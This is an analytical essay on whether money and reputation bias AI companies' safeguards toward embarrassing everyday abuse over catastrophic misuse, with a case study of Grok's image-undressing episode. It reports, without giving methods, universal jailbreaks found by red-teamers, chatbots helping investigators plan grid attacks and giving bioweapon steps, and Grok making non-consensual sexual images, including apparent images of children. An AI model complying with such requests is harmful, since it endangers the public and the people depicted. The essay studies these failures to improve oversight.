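# Do commercial and reputational incentives steer AI safeguards toward visible everyday abuse?

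## The claim and the argument it threatens

AI companies try to stop people from using their systems to do harm, and those harms vary widely in scale. One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, answered a call from a man who claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played an AI clone of her daughter's voice crying for help. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* that Del Mastro followed the man's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, though her daughter was at work the whole time.

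In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the announcement also covered cyberattacks and surveillance. Anthropic was describing its own success, and the harm it described was only potential. But a working biological weapon, unlike a phone scam, could kill very large numbers of people.

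The call to Del Mastro is a case of everyday abuse, which is frequent misuse that harms one or a few people at a time, such as scams, harassment and sexual deepfakes (fake intimate images of real people). Catastrophic misuse is rare but could kill or harm very many people or do vast damage. It includes help with a biological weapon or with an attack on a power grid.

Critics of AI companies say that commercial and reputational incentives lead the companies to focus their safeguards on everyday abuse, or at least on the kinds that embarrass them, rather than on catastrophic misuse, which gets no press coverage until it happens. If they are right, this undermines a common and reassuring argument about how the world adapts to AI.

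### Safeguards and where they act

A safeguard is any measure that stops or catches misuse of a model. Developers can add safeguards at several points, from choosing the training data to deciding who may use the model.

Developers build some safeguards into models during training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers removing dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns, for example, virology that would help someone make a weapon. Developers also train models to refuse. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated well. In adversarial training, developers write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them.

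Filters act later, while people are using the model. The usual filter is a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. Classifiers need additional computing power, which adds to a company's running costs.

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a person who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone who asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires to touch together. Companies therefore also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse and ban users who show them.

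The remaining option is to limit access. A company can open a risky model only to vetted users, release it in stages, or keep it on its own servers instead of publishing the weights, the numbers that make the model work. Once the weights are public, anyone can strip out the refusals and switch off the filters, and the company cannot recall the copies. Access limits can be very weak. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, tested six voice-cloning products in 2025, and Arshad says that four of them asked users only to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice.

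The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI safeguards by trying to defeat them with the developer's consent, a practice called red-teaming. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to answer most forbidden requests in a category. A safeguard is therefore best judged by how much work it takes to defeat and by what it is meant to block. The institute points out that a company may design an extra monitoring model against only one category of request, which leaves the other categories much more exposed. Companies that build safeguards are therefore choosing, knowingly or not, which harms to guard against most.

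### The inoculation argument

The reassuring argument compares minor misuse to a vaccine, a small dose of harm that prepares the defences for a large one. It has four steps:

1. Minor misuse of AI is frequent.
2. People notice it.
3. Defenders respond.
4. The response also protects against severe misuse.

The clearest corporate source for this argument is OpenAI, which once held back GPT-2, an early language model, because of concerns about malicious use. At the time, OpenAI expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it thought safety lessons could come only from treating the weak systems of the day with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, instead describes steady progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Under the resulting policy, which OpenAI calls iterative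 deployment, it releases a model, watches what people do with it, fixes what goes wrong, and then releases a stronger one. Its list of misuses includes scams and phishing. The earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" and for society to work out what it wants while the stakes are still fairly low.

OpenAI also writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, still argued that the post subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection is strongest for catastrophic misuse, because such evidence may not exist until people have died.

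*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change what AI can do or who can get it, which include most of the safeguards above, from adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread. Its running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, fraudulent messages tailored to one target. A company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that a successful thief gains less (remedy). Society adapts through a repeating cycle of assessing risks, looking for responses, putting them in place and measuring whether they work. Incident reports feed into the risk assessment.

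Bernardi and colleagues describe the mechanism behind the inoculation argument but don't promise that it works in time. They note that adaptation can be proactive as well as reactive, and that society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood. They also warn that some harms may be permanent if a pathway to them stays open even briefly. Learning from the first case of such a harm is no use, so the argument depends entirely on what defenders learned from smaller ones.

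The frequency step is secure. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints of AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million. The notice step is less secure. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimated that 15 million American adults lost money to scams in 2025, and that 12% of the scams people reported involved AI or a deepfake. If that share held across all the victims, about 1.8 million people lost money to AI scams, some eighty times the number of FBI complaints. Comparing a survey estimate with a complaint count is crude, but the gap suggests that most AI scams never reach anyone whose job is to learn from them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that this is partly because victims of AI-driven fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment.

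The response step does happen, and Google DeepMind (2024) is a good example. Its researchers and their collaborators collected nearly 200 media reports of misuse published between January 2023 and March 2024 and sorted the tactics into categories. Teams across Google used the results to build better safeguards. This is a sensible way to learn, but press reports cover only the misuse that journalists found and thought worth publishing.

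The remaining question is transfer, or how well a defence built against one kind of misuse works against another. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies how voices persuade, told Arshad that families should agree on a secret code word so they don't rely on voice alone to know who is calling. That is a good defence against fake kidnappings but does nothing against a pathogen. A system that spots banned users when they return under new names might help with both. Whether real defences are more like the code word or the ban system is an empirical question. The best place to look for an answer is hacking, where everyday and catastrophic misuse require the same skills.

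### Where the claim strikes, and three ways to read it

Critics who make the claim about incentives can grant that minor misuse is frequent and that people notice it. They dispute the parts of the argument about response and transfer. On response, they say companies react to embarrassment, which is a poor guide to harm. A fraud that empties a thousand bank accounts may embarrass no particular AI company, while one grotesque image with a chatbot's name on it can stay in the news for a week. On transfer, they say a company trying to end a scandal will choose the easiest measure that ends it, usually a block on the specific thing in the news, which teaches little about stopping someone from building a weapon.

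Even if all this is true, part of the inoculation argument still holds. Banks, police forces, hospitals and families adapt too, and their actions don't depend on an AI company's public image. But they need time to adapt. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when malicious people can readily use it. Strong safeguards on the leading models lengthen this buffer. If companies neglect safeguards against catastrophic misuse, everyone else has less time to prepare for it.

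People who argue about the claim often have different claims in mind, and at least three need separating.

- The incentive version: companies have stronger reasons of money and reputation to stop visible abuse than to stop catastrophic misuse.
- The spending version: companies in fact put more money, staff and computing power into stopping visible abuse.
- The shortfall version: companies spend too little on catastrophic misuse relative to the harm at stake.

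The incentive version can be true even if the spending version is false, because laws, public promises or the convictions of a company's own staff may outweigh the incentives. Even if the spending version is true, there may be no shortfall. Everyday abuse happens constantly and takes a lot of moderators and computing to handle, so a company could spend most of its budget on it and still have bought every worthwhile protection against a biological weapon.

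The shortfall version can also hold at a company that spends most of its budget on catastrophic misuse, because the test is what the next dollar would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would kill a million people and has one chance in ten thousand of happening in a given year. The expected toll is a hundred deaths a year, though in nearly every year nobody dies. A safeguard that halved the chance would save fifty lives a year on average, but the company that paid for it would almost never see any sign that it had worked. A company could easily underspend on such a safeguard without any bias toward visible abuse.

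The usual economic explanation by itself predicts too little protection across the board, not a bias toward preventing visible abuse. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and when they fall on outsiders. Their example, non-consensual intimate imagery, is itself everyday abuse. To explain the bias, one has to add that embarrassment restores some of the missing incentive, and does so more for visible abuse than for other harms.

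### What each version predicts

Spending would be the most direct evidence, but outsiders can see little of it because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. Outsiders can more easily observe when a company introduces a safeguard, how hard the safeguard is to defeat, and what the company does when it becomes expensive.

| | Incentive version | Spending version | Shortfall version |
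|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fixes for visible abuse follow quickly on a scandal. Protection against catastrophic misuse comes before release only where something other than publicity demands it. | Protection against visible abuse is ready at release. Protection against catastrophic misuse is thinner or comes later. | Companies release models with known gaps in protection against catastrophic misuse. |
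| Difficulty of defeat | Defences grow strongest where bad press is likeliest. | Red-teamers need longest to break the defences against visible abuse. | Determined attackers can still afford to break the defences against catastrophic misuse, even if these are the strongest a company has. |
| Cost | A company keeps the safeguard whose loss the public would notice. | Cuts fall first on protection against catastrophic misuse. | A company turns down safeguards that cost little beside the harm they would be expected to prevent. |

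A safeguard that appears a week after a scandal is good evidence that embarrassment prompts the company to act. It is also evidence that the company had not spent enough on that abuse beforehand, which fits poorly with the idea that companies focus their effort on visible abuse. A run of scandals followed by hasty repairs would therefore support the incentive version of the claim and, if anything, weaken the spending version.

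How hard a safeguard is to defeat can also be a misleading measure of spending. The UK AI Security Institute often found it much easier to jailbreak models for other requests than for biological misuse. This appears to count against the spending version of the claim, and the institute does attribute the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. But it adds that a category with few innocent uses may be easier to defend, because blocking it annoys fewer customers. That may explain some of the difference between biological misuse and other categories.

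Biology also casts doubt on the assumption that catastrophic misuse is invisible until it happens. Anthropic's September announcement made national news although it described no completed attack. In August 2026, Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that hundreds of users had asked chatbots about topics such as making pathogens airborne, and that in several cases the models had given detailed step-by-step instructions. Companies can be embarrassed by a catastrophe that has not occurred, and can earn credit for preventing one. Strong defences in biology are therefore compatible with the incentive version, provided that companies have come to fear bad publicity about biological weapons.

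A better test would be catastrophic misuse that has had less attention. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in planning an attack on the power grid and a bombing meant to kill many people. That fits the shortfall version fairly well, though the report cannot settle how useful the help was. It does not establish the spending version, because the chatbots might have failed just as easily on scams.

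## Why a company might favour defences against visible abuse

The idea that an organisation will guard against frequent small harms and neglect rare enormous ones predates AI. Economists developed parts of it in work on nuclear plants and teachers' pay, and political scientists tested a version of it in research on American voters and natural disasters. Some of their explanations apply better to AI companies than others do, and one of the best known is much weaker for companies as large as today's leading developers.

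### Harm that falls on outsiders

Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to prevent harms that fall on outsiders, which economists call negative externalities. A driver whose new car catches fire can sue the manufacturer and buy a different make next time. But a woman whose photograph a stranger turns into pornography with an AI tool was probably never the toolmaker's customer, so she has no subscription to cancel.

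Companies bear some of the cost of everyday abuse. Journalists ask for comment and regulators send letters often enough that a manager can budget for it. Catastrophic misuse may cost a company nothing until it happens, when what the company owes may exceed its total assets.

### Losses capped at what the company is worth

A company that already owes more than it can pay has nothing further to lose by owing more. The economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to safety. In his model a business chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More care lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *L*. Society does best when the business minimises

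*x + p(x)L*,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. But suppose the business must pay for any accident it causes and owns only *y*, which is less than *L*. If it cares only about its average outcome, it will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead. The smaller *y* is, the less it spends on care, and below some level it spends nothing. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions.

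Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, applied the point to AI in 2026, in a passage quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026). He imagined a malicious user causing $5 trillion of damage in a cyberattack with a model made by Anthropic, a company he valued at $800 billion. Lawsuits on that scale would bankrupt Anthropic several times over, so Ball saw "little incentive" for any company to avoid such a harm if doing so cost real money now. Ball was then at a think tank and has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

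Baker replies that the incentive is large, though smaller than it should be. He puts the chance of the $5 trillion event at 1 in 10,000, which makes society's expected loss $500 million. He caps the company's loss at $400 billion, half its market value, because claims of that size would already bankrupt it. Its expected loss is therefore $40 million, or 8% of society's. If the first dollars spent on safety do the most good, as Baker assumes, the company would spend $13.3 million, which is 38% of the $35.2 million society would want it to spend. A cap can therefore distort spending less than the expected losses alone suggest.

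Baker's cap is probably too low, because owners whose company goes bankrupt lose all $800 billion of its value, including the part that creditors could never collect. With the cap at $800 billion, the same assumptions give spending of about $19 million.

### A worked example

The following example, with invented figures, compares a scandal with a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $100 billion faces two risks each year: a 50% chance of a scandal that would cost it $1 billion, and a 0.1% chance that someone uses its model to do $5 trillion of damage. It can buy one safeguard that halves the first risk and another that halves the second, each for $100 million a year.

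The scandal costs the company an average of $0.5 billion a year, so the first safeguard saves it $0.25 billion a year and is well worth buying. The catastrophe could cost the company at most the $100 billion it is worth. A 0.1% chance of that loss each year costs the company an average of $0.1 billion a year. Halving that chance saves $0.05 billion, which is half the price of the second safeguard. A company that follows its own interest therefore buys the first safeguard and declines the second, even though the second would save society $2.5 billion a year.

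Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

| Yearly figures | Company worth $100bn | Company worth $1.75tn |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each safeguard | $0.1bn | $0.1bn |
| Company's saving from the scandal safeguard | $0.25bn | $0.25bn |
| Company's saving from the catastrophe safeguard | $0.05bn | $0.875bn |
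| Society's saving from the catastrophe safeguard | $2.5bn | $2.5bn |

The larger company buys both safeguards, and the catastrophe safeguard now saves it more money. On these figures, the catastrophe safeguard pays for itself at any company worth more than $200 billion, and saves more than the scandal safeguard at any company worth more than $500 billion. Capped losses therefore give small developers a strong reason to favour defences against visible abuse, but may give the largest developers no such reason.

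The largest companies still have too little incentive to prevent catastrophes. A company worth $1.75 trillion would turn down a catastrophe safeguard that cost $1 billion a year because it would save the company only $0.875 billion a year, even though society would gain $2.5 billion.

The result for the larger company depends on some generous assumptions, including that a scandal costs $1 billion whatever the company's size. If a scandal instead costs 1% of the company's value, the scandal safeguard saves the larger company $4.375 billion, five times as much as the catastrophe safeguard, which is the same ratio as at the small company. Both safeguards would still pay for themselves, so the bias would matter only if the company were short of something money can't quickly buy, such as skilled staff. Stock market data on hacking give some support to the assumption of a fixed cost. *Who Pays?*,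 an analysis of AI-powered cyberattacks by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that small attacks cause only minor, short-term dips in share prices, while major ones can cause long and significant falls.

The probability matters more, and nobody knows it. At Baker's one chance in 10,000, the catastrophe safeguard saves the $1.75 trillion company only $87.5 million, which is less than it costs. The same is true if the probability stays at 0.1% but the company has only a one in ten chance of being blamed. Blame is far from certain when a criminal did the damage, and the law can make it less likely. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have given AI companies broad protection from liability. In May 2026 it withdrew that support and endorsed mandatory outside safety audits, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois*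 (2026).

Safeguards against catastrophe may also cost a company more than safeguards against visible abuse, because they are likelier to delay a release. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover the cost of a leading model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay reduces their returns. He was objecting to government limits on access to new models, but a company's own safety tests can cause delay too. A company can release an image generator and repair its filters after bad press, but it can't sensibly wait until after release to fix its safeguards against biological weapons.

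### How liability rules change the sum

The example assumes strict liability, meaning that the company pays for any catastrophe, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives companies a stronger incentive to take care, because taking enough care removes their liability rather than just making it less likely.

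If a court would treat the catastrophe safeguard as required care, the $100 billion company would remove its whole expected liability of $0.1 billion a year by buying it, not just half. That saving equals the safeguard's price, so, counting only legal losses, any company worth more than $100 billion would gain by buying it. Under strict liability, the threshold is $200 billion. But a court would have to know what adequate care against a novel weapon looks like, and it would usually decide after the disaster.

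Insurance could help too, but companies with capped losses have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium insuring losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Governments can make cover compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a client is, and weakens the incentive to take care when they can't. An insurer of AI companies would need to know whether a filter works, which is hard even for specialists to judge. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers. It would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Competitors would at least understand the technology and have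 their own money at stake.

### Effort goes where someone can measure it

In practice, a company's managers divide their time and budgets among many tasks, and their superiors judge them on the work they see. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the company as a single decision-maker that knows its own risks.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a worker splits a fixed week between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. A bonus for the measured task leads the worker to spend less time on the other, and a larger bonus makes the neglect worse. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat salary or give the two tasks to different people.

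A manager at an AI company can count complaints and hostile headlines about everyday abuse every week, but catastrophes are too rare to count this way. In the worked example, a company has a 98% chance of going twenty years without a catastrophe if it lacks the catastrophe safeguard, and a 99% chance if it has one. After twenty years without a catastrophe, the board would have learned almost nothing about whether the safeguard had helped. It could judge the scandal safeguard much sooner, because the chance of going four years without a scandal is 6% without that safeguard and 32% with it.

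Companies don't become less likely to reward staff for reducing complaints as they grow. A company worth $1.75 trillion may have an excellent reason to prevent a catastrophe and still promote people for that work.

Companies can get round part of the problem by measuring how well their safeguards resist attack. Red-teamers such as those at the UK AI Security Institute can report how much work it takes to break a safeguard, and a manager can try to raise that figure. Following Holmström and Milgrom's advice, a company could also make a separate team responsible for preventing catastrophic misuse and judge it on such tests. Another approach is to price disasters in advance. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should do the same for the most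 severe AI risks.

### No credit for the disaster that did not happen

People outside a company also find it hard to reward prevention. The best-known evidence comes from American elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal disaster spending in the country's 3,141 counties. They separated spending on relief after disasters from spending on preparation, such as flood protection and training for firefighters. They also accounted for lasting differences between counties and national changes from one election to the next.

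Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, including more than $7 within a single election cycle. The delay before benefits appear therefore can't fully explain why voters didn't reward preparedness spending.

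Healy and Malhotra offer several possible reasons without testing which is right. Two apply directly to AI safeguards. Voters can't see how bad a flood would have been without the preparations, and journalists cover dramatic rescues more readily than precautions. Another reason applies less well. Relief consisted mostly of payments to individuals, and people may prefer receiving money to a public benefit. A company that cleans up after a deepfake scandal usually doesn't pay the public, so the incentive to favour repair over prevention could be weaker for AI companies than for presidents.

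Later research also disputes that voters care so little about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* draws on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, and argues that legislators underestimate public support for it. If so, politicians neglect prevention partly because they misjudge what would win them votes. Company executives could make the same mistake about customers.

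Unlike a government that builds flood defences, an AI company can point to the individuals it stopped, as Anthropic did in its September announcement about biological weapons. But such announcements are risky. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025), written after Anthropic disclosed that attackers had misused its models for hacking, argues that markets have historically punished companies for such disclosures but not competitors that stayed silent. A company that searches hard for catastrophic misuse and reports what it finds can therefore seem less safe than a company that doesn't search.

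### Forces on the other side

Many people who run AI companies say they fear what they are building, and there is reason to believe them. Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Companies that recruit from this field will employ people who want strong protection against catastrophe even when it isn't profitable.

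But commercial pressure may override sincere fear. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the founders of both companies set out to protect the world from unrestrained corporate AI, and that market incentives then captured them too.

Some critics think companies have a commercial incentive to emphasise catastrophic risks rather than everyday abuse. Alexander describes, and rejects, the theory that companies talk about extinction to distract people from everyday harms. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports a related accusation that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", or advertising a product by stressing how dangerous it is. If either theory were right, a company would gain by appearing to take catastrophe seriously. It might then build real safeguards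 to support that image, though issuing warnings would cost much less.

Business customers reward safeguards against embarrassment more than safeguards that stop AI from helping people build weapons. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website wants one that won't insult its clients, and will pay extra for it. The bank would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but it can do little to prevent one by choosing a different supplier.

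Investors have mixed interests. Someone who owns shares in only one AI company can lose no more than their stake, while their possible gains have no such limit, which makes gambles attractive. For a pension fund that owns a slice of the whole stock market, a $5 trillion disaster would also damage its other holdings. The fund should therefore want the catastrophe safeguard even at the $100 billion company, provided it knows the safeguard exists. The Takshashila Institution asked in 2025 whether Anthropic's incentives would change if it were a listed company. Anthropic has since listed, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that its shares were well above their offer price days after it announced a delay to its next model.

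Fear of regulation is probably a stronger force. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, grants that leading developers have strong incentives to avoid catastrophic failures that would hurt their reputations and provoke a regulatory backlash. States could also regulate. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that American states have an opening, and a moral duty, to protect their citizens if Congress does not act.

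Regulators can also avoid the cap on losses by penalising a missing safeguard before anyone dies, while the company can still pay. In the worked example, the catastrophe safeguard costs the $100 billion company $0.05 billion a year more than it saves in expected losses. A one-in-ten yearly chance of a $1 billion fine for not having the safeguard would add $0.1 billion a year to those savings, enough to justify buying it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for similar measures, including government power to block dangerous models and penalties that depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic has an interest in such rules because they would also bind competitors that might otherwise spend less on safety.

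One disaster might also end the whole industry, through bans or a collapse in public trust. This adds little to a company's incentive to guard its own models, because the company already stands to lose everything if one of them causes the disaster. But it does expose the company to its competitors' risks. If four competitors each run a 0.1% risk of causing such a disaster each year, the company faces roughly a further 0.4% annual chance of ruin that its own filters can't reduce. It therefore has good reason to support common standards or a mutual insurer, and to share its safety methods with competitors.

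### When abuse pays

Visible abuse often benefits a company as well as harming it, which the argument so far leaves out. People who make sexual images of strangers use the product, and may pay for it. Outrage can bring new users. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has pursued targets for user engagement, and Meta has earned money from scam advertisements. A filter can also block innocent requests and drive away the customers who made them.

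Suppose the scandal safeguard in the worked example also cost the $100 billion company $0.2 billion a year in lost profit. Its total cost would then be $0.3 billion, more than the $0.25 billion it saves, and the company would buy neither that safeguard nor the one against catastrophe. Someone who saw only the resulting scandals might wrongly conclude that the company had neglected everyday abuse to concentrate on catastrophe.

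Catastrophic misuse brings in much less money than everyday abuse, and help with pathogens has so few innocent uses that a company loses little revenue by refusing it. Refusing help with hacking would lose more, because the security staff who defend a company's network ask for much the same help as the criminals attacking it. If lost revenue were the only cost, blocking help with biological weapons could be cheaper for a company than stopping its users from making fake nude images of strangers.

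## Grok and the undressing of real people

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, reported in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that by August 2025 it had filters against biological weapons running on all its products. Four months later it gave everyone on X, the social network it owns, a tool that could digitally undress the people in other users' photographs. Critics who say that companies guard best against embarrassing misuse would have expected xAI to block the undressing of real people before it blocked help with biological weapons.

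### Eleven days

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has a public account on X. A user can reply to someone's photograph, tag the account and ask for a change, and Grok posts the altered picture in the same thread for anyone to see. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out how much trouble this saves an abuser. Making a fake nude of a classmate used to mean finding a specialised app, uploading a photograph, generating the image in private and then posting it somewhere else. On X, one public request did all of this.

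X released the editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, in their New York Times analysis *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

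The best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexualised comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, and sorted them with the help of AI. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Applied to all 4.6 million images, those proportions give about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appear to show children.

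The second figure rests on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and guessing a stranger's age from a picture adds an error that is harder to quantify. For the 3 million, the definition matters more than sampling error. The CCDH counted any picture of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not determine who had consented. Some of the 3 million are presumably pictures that people requested of themselves.

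Two other counts, the Times's own and the one in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), were somewhat lower. They used different methods and narrower or vaguer definitions.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
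| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

Even the lowest share implies 1.8 million images of women in nine days. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues.

### Two fixes in a week

On 2 January, a post on Grok's account read "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A chatbot's posts are weak evidence of what its maker is doing. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson for X put the responsibility on users, telling reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

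Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until the 9th to explain itself. On the 8th (the 9th, according to The Independent), X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, though critics said X was now charging for the abuse rather than stopping it.

Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, and whether it had taken proper steps to keep illegal images from British users. By 22 January, authorities in India, Malaysia and the United States had also started investigations. Some countries, notably Malaysia, banned Grok, and some of the bans ended after X added safeguards, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database.

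X went further on 14 January. As *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes, Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for any user in any country. But X blocked newly generated images of real people in such clothes only where those images are illegal.

Reporters found gaps within days. Conger and colleagues saw Grok ignore most requests for bikinis but supply leotards and one-piece swimsuits instead. X's worldwide rule covered only Grok's account on X, not its separate app and website. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, said people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. xAI promised to block images of real people in revealing clothes on the app too, again only where they are illegal. Washington Post reporters found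 that American users could still make them. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### What survived the fixes

The best evidence on how well the restrictions worked comes from Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. From 19 February to 27 March they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, and examined some 50,000 in which it had produced an image. Using an AI model and human checkers, they found about 1,500 of these (3%) in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person without that person's consent and Grok had complied.

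This 3% and the CCDH's 65% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that X had solved most of the problem. The CCDH counted every picture of a person in a swimsuit, whatever the user had asked for. The Delft team also couldn't retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those images for breaking its rules. The drop was probably large, but nobody has measured it. The Delft study does show that the abuse continued throughout the five weeks and that private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the targets.

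In June, Wired reporters found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still accessible on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), a French account of the investigation, adds that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

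Ofcom has been investigating for almost eleven months and has not accused X of breaking the law. The law is part of the difficulty. On 3 February 2026 Ofcom explained that the Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography, and services where users share content with one another. If a chatbot makes an image for one user without searching the internet, the Act generally does not cover it unless it is pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's own app and website, where X's restrictions were also weakest.

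Ofcom continued investigating X itself. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it announced a February and March audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts it controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content. It set aside the duties to children after X fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with the Grok reports. Before Ofcom can rule against X, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company reply. It had not issued one by October, and promised another update before the end of the year.

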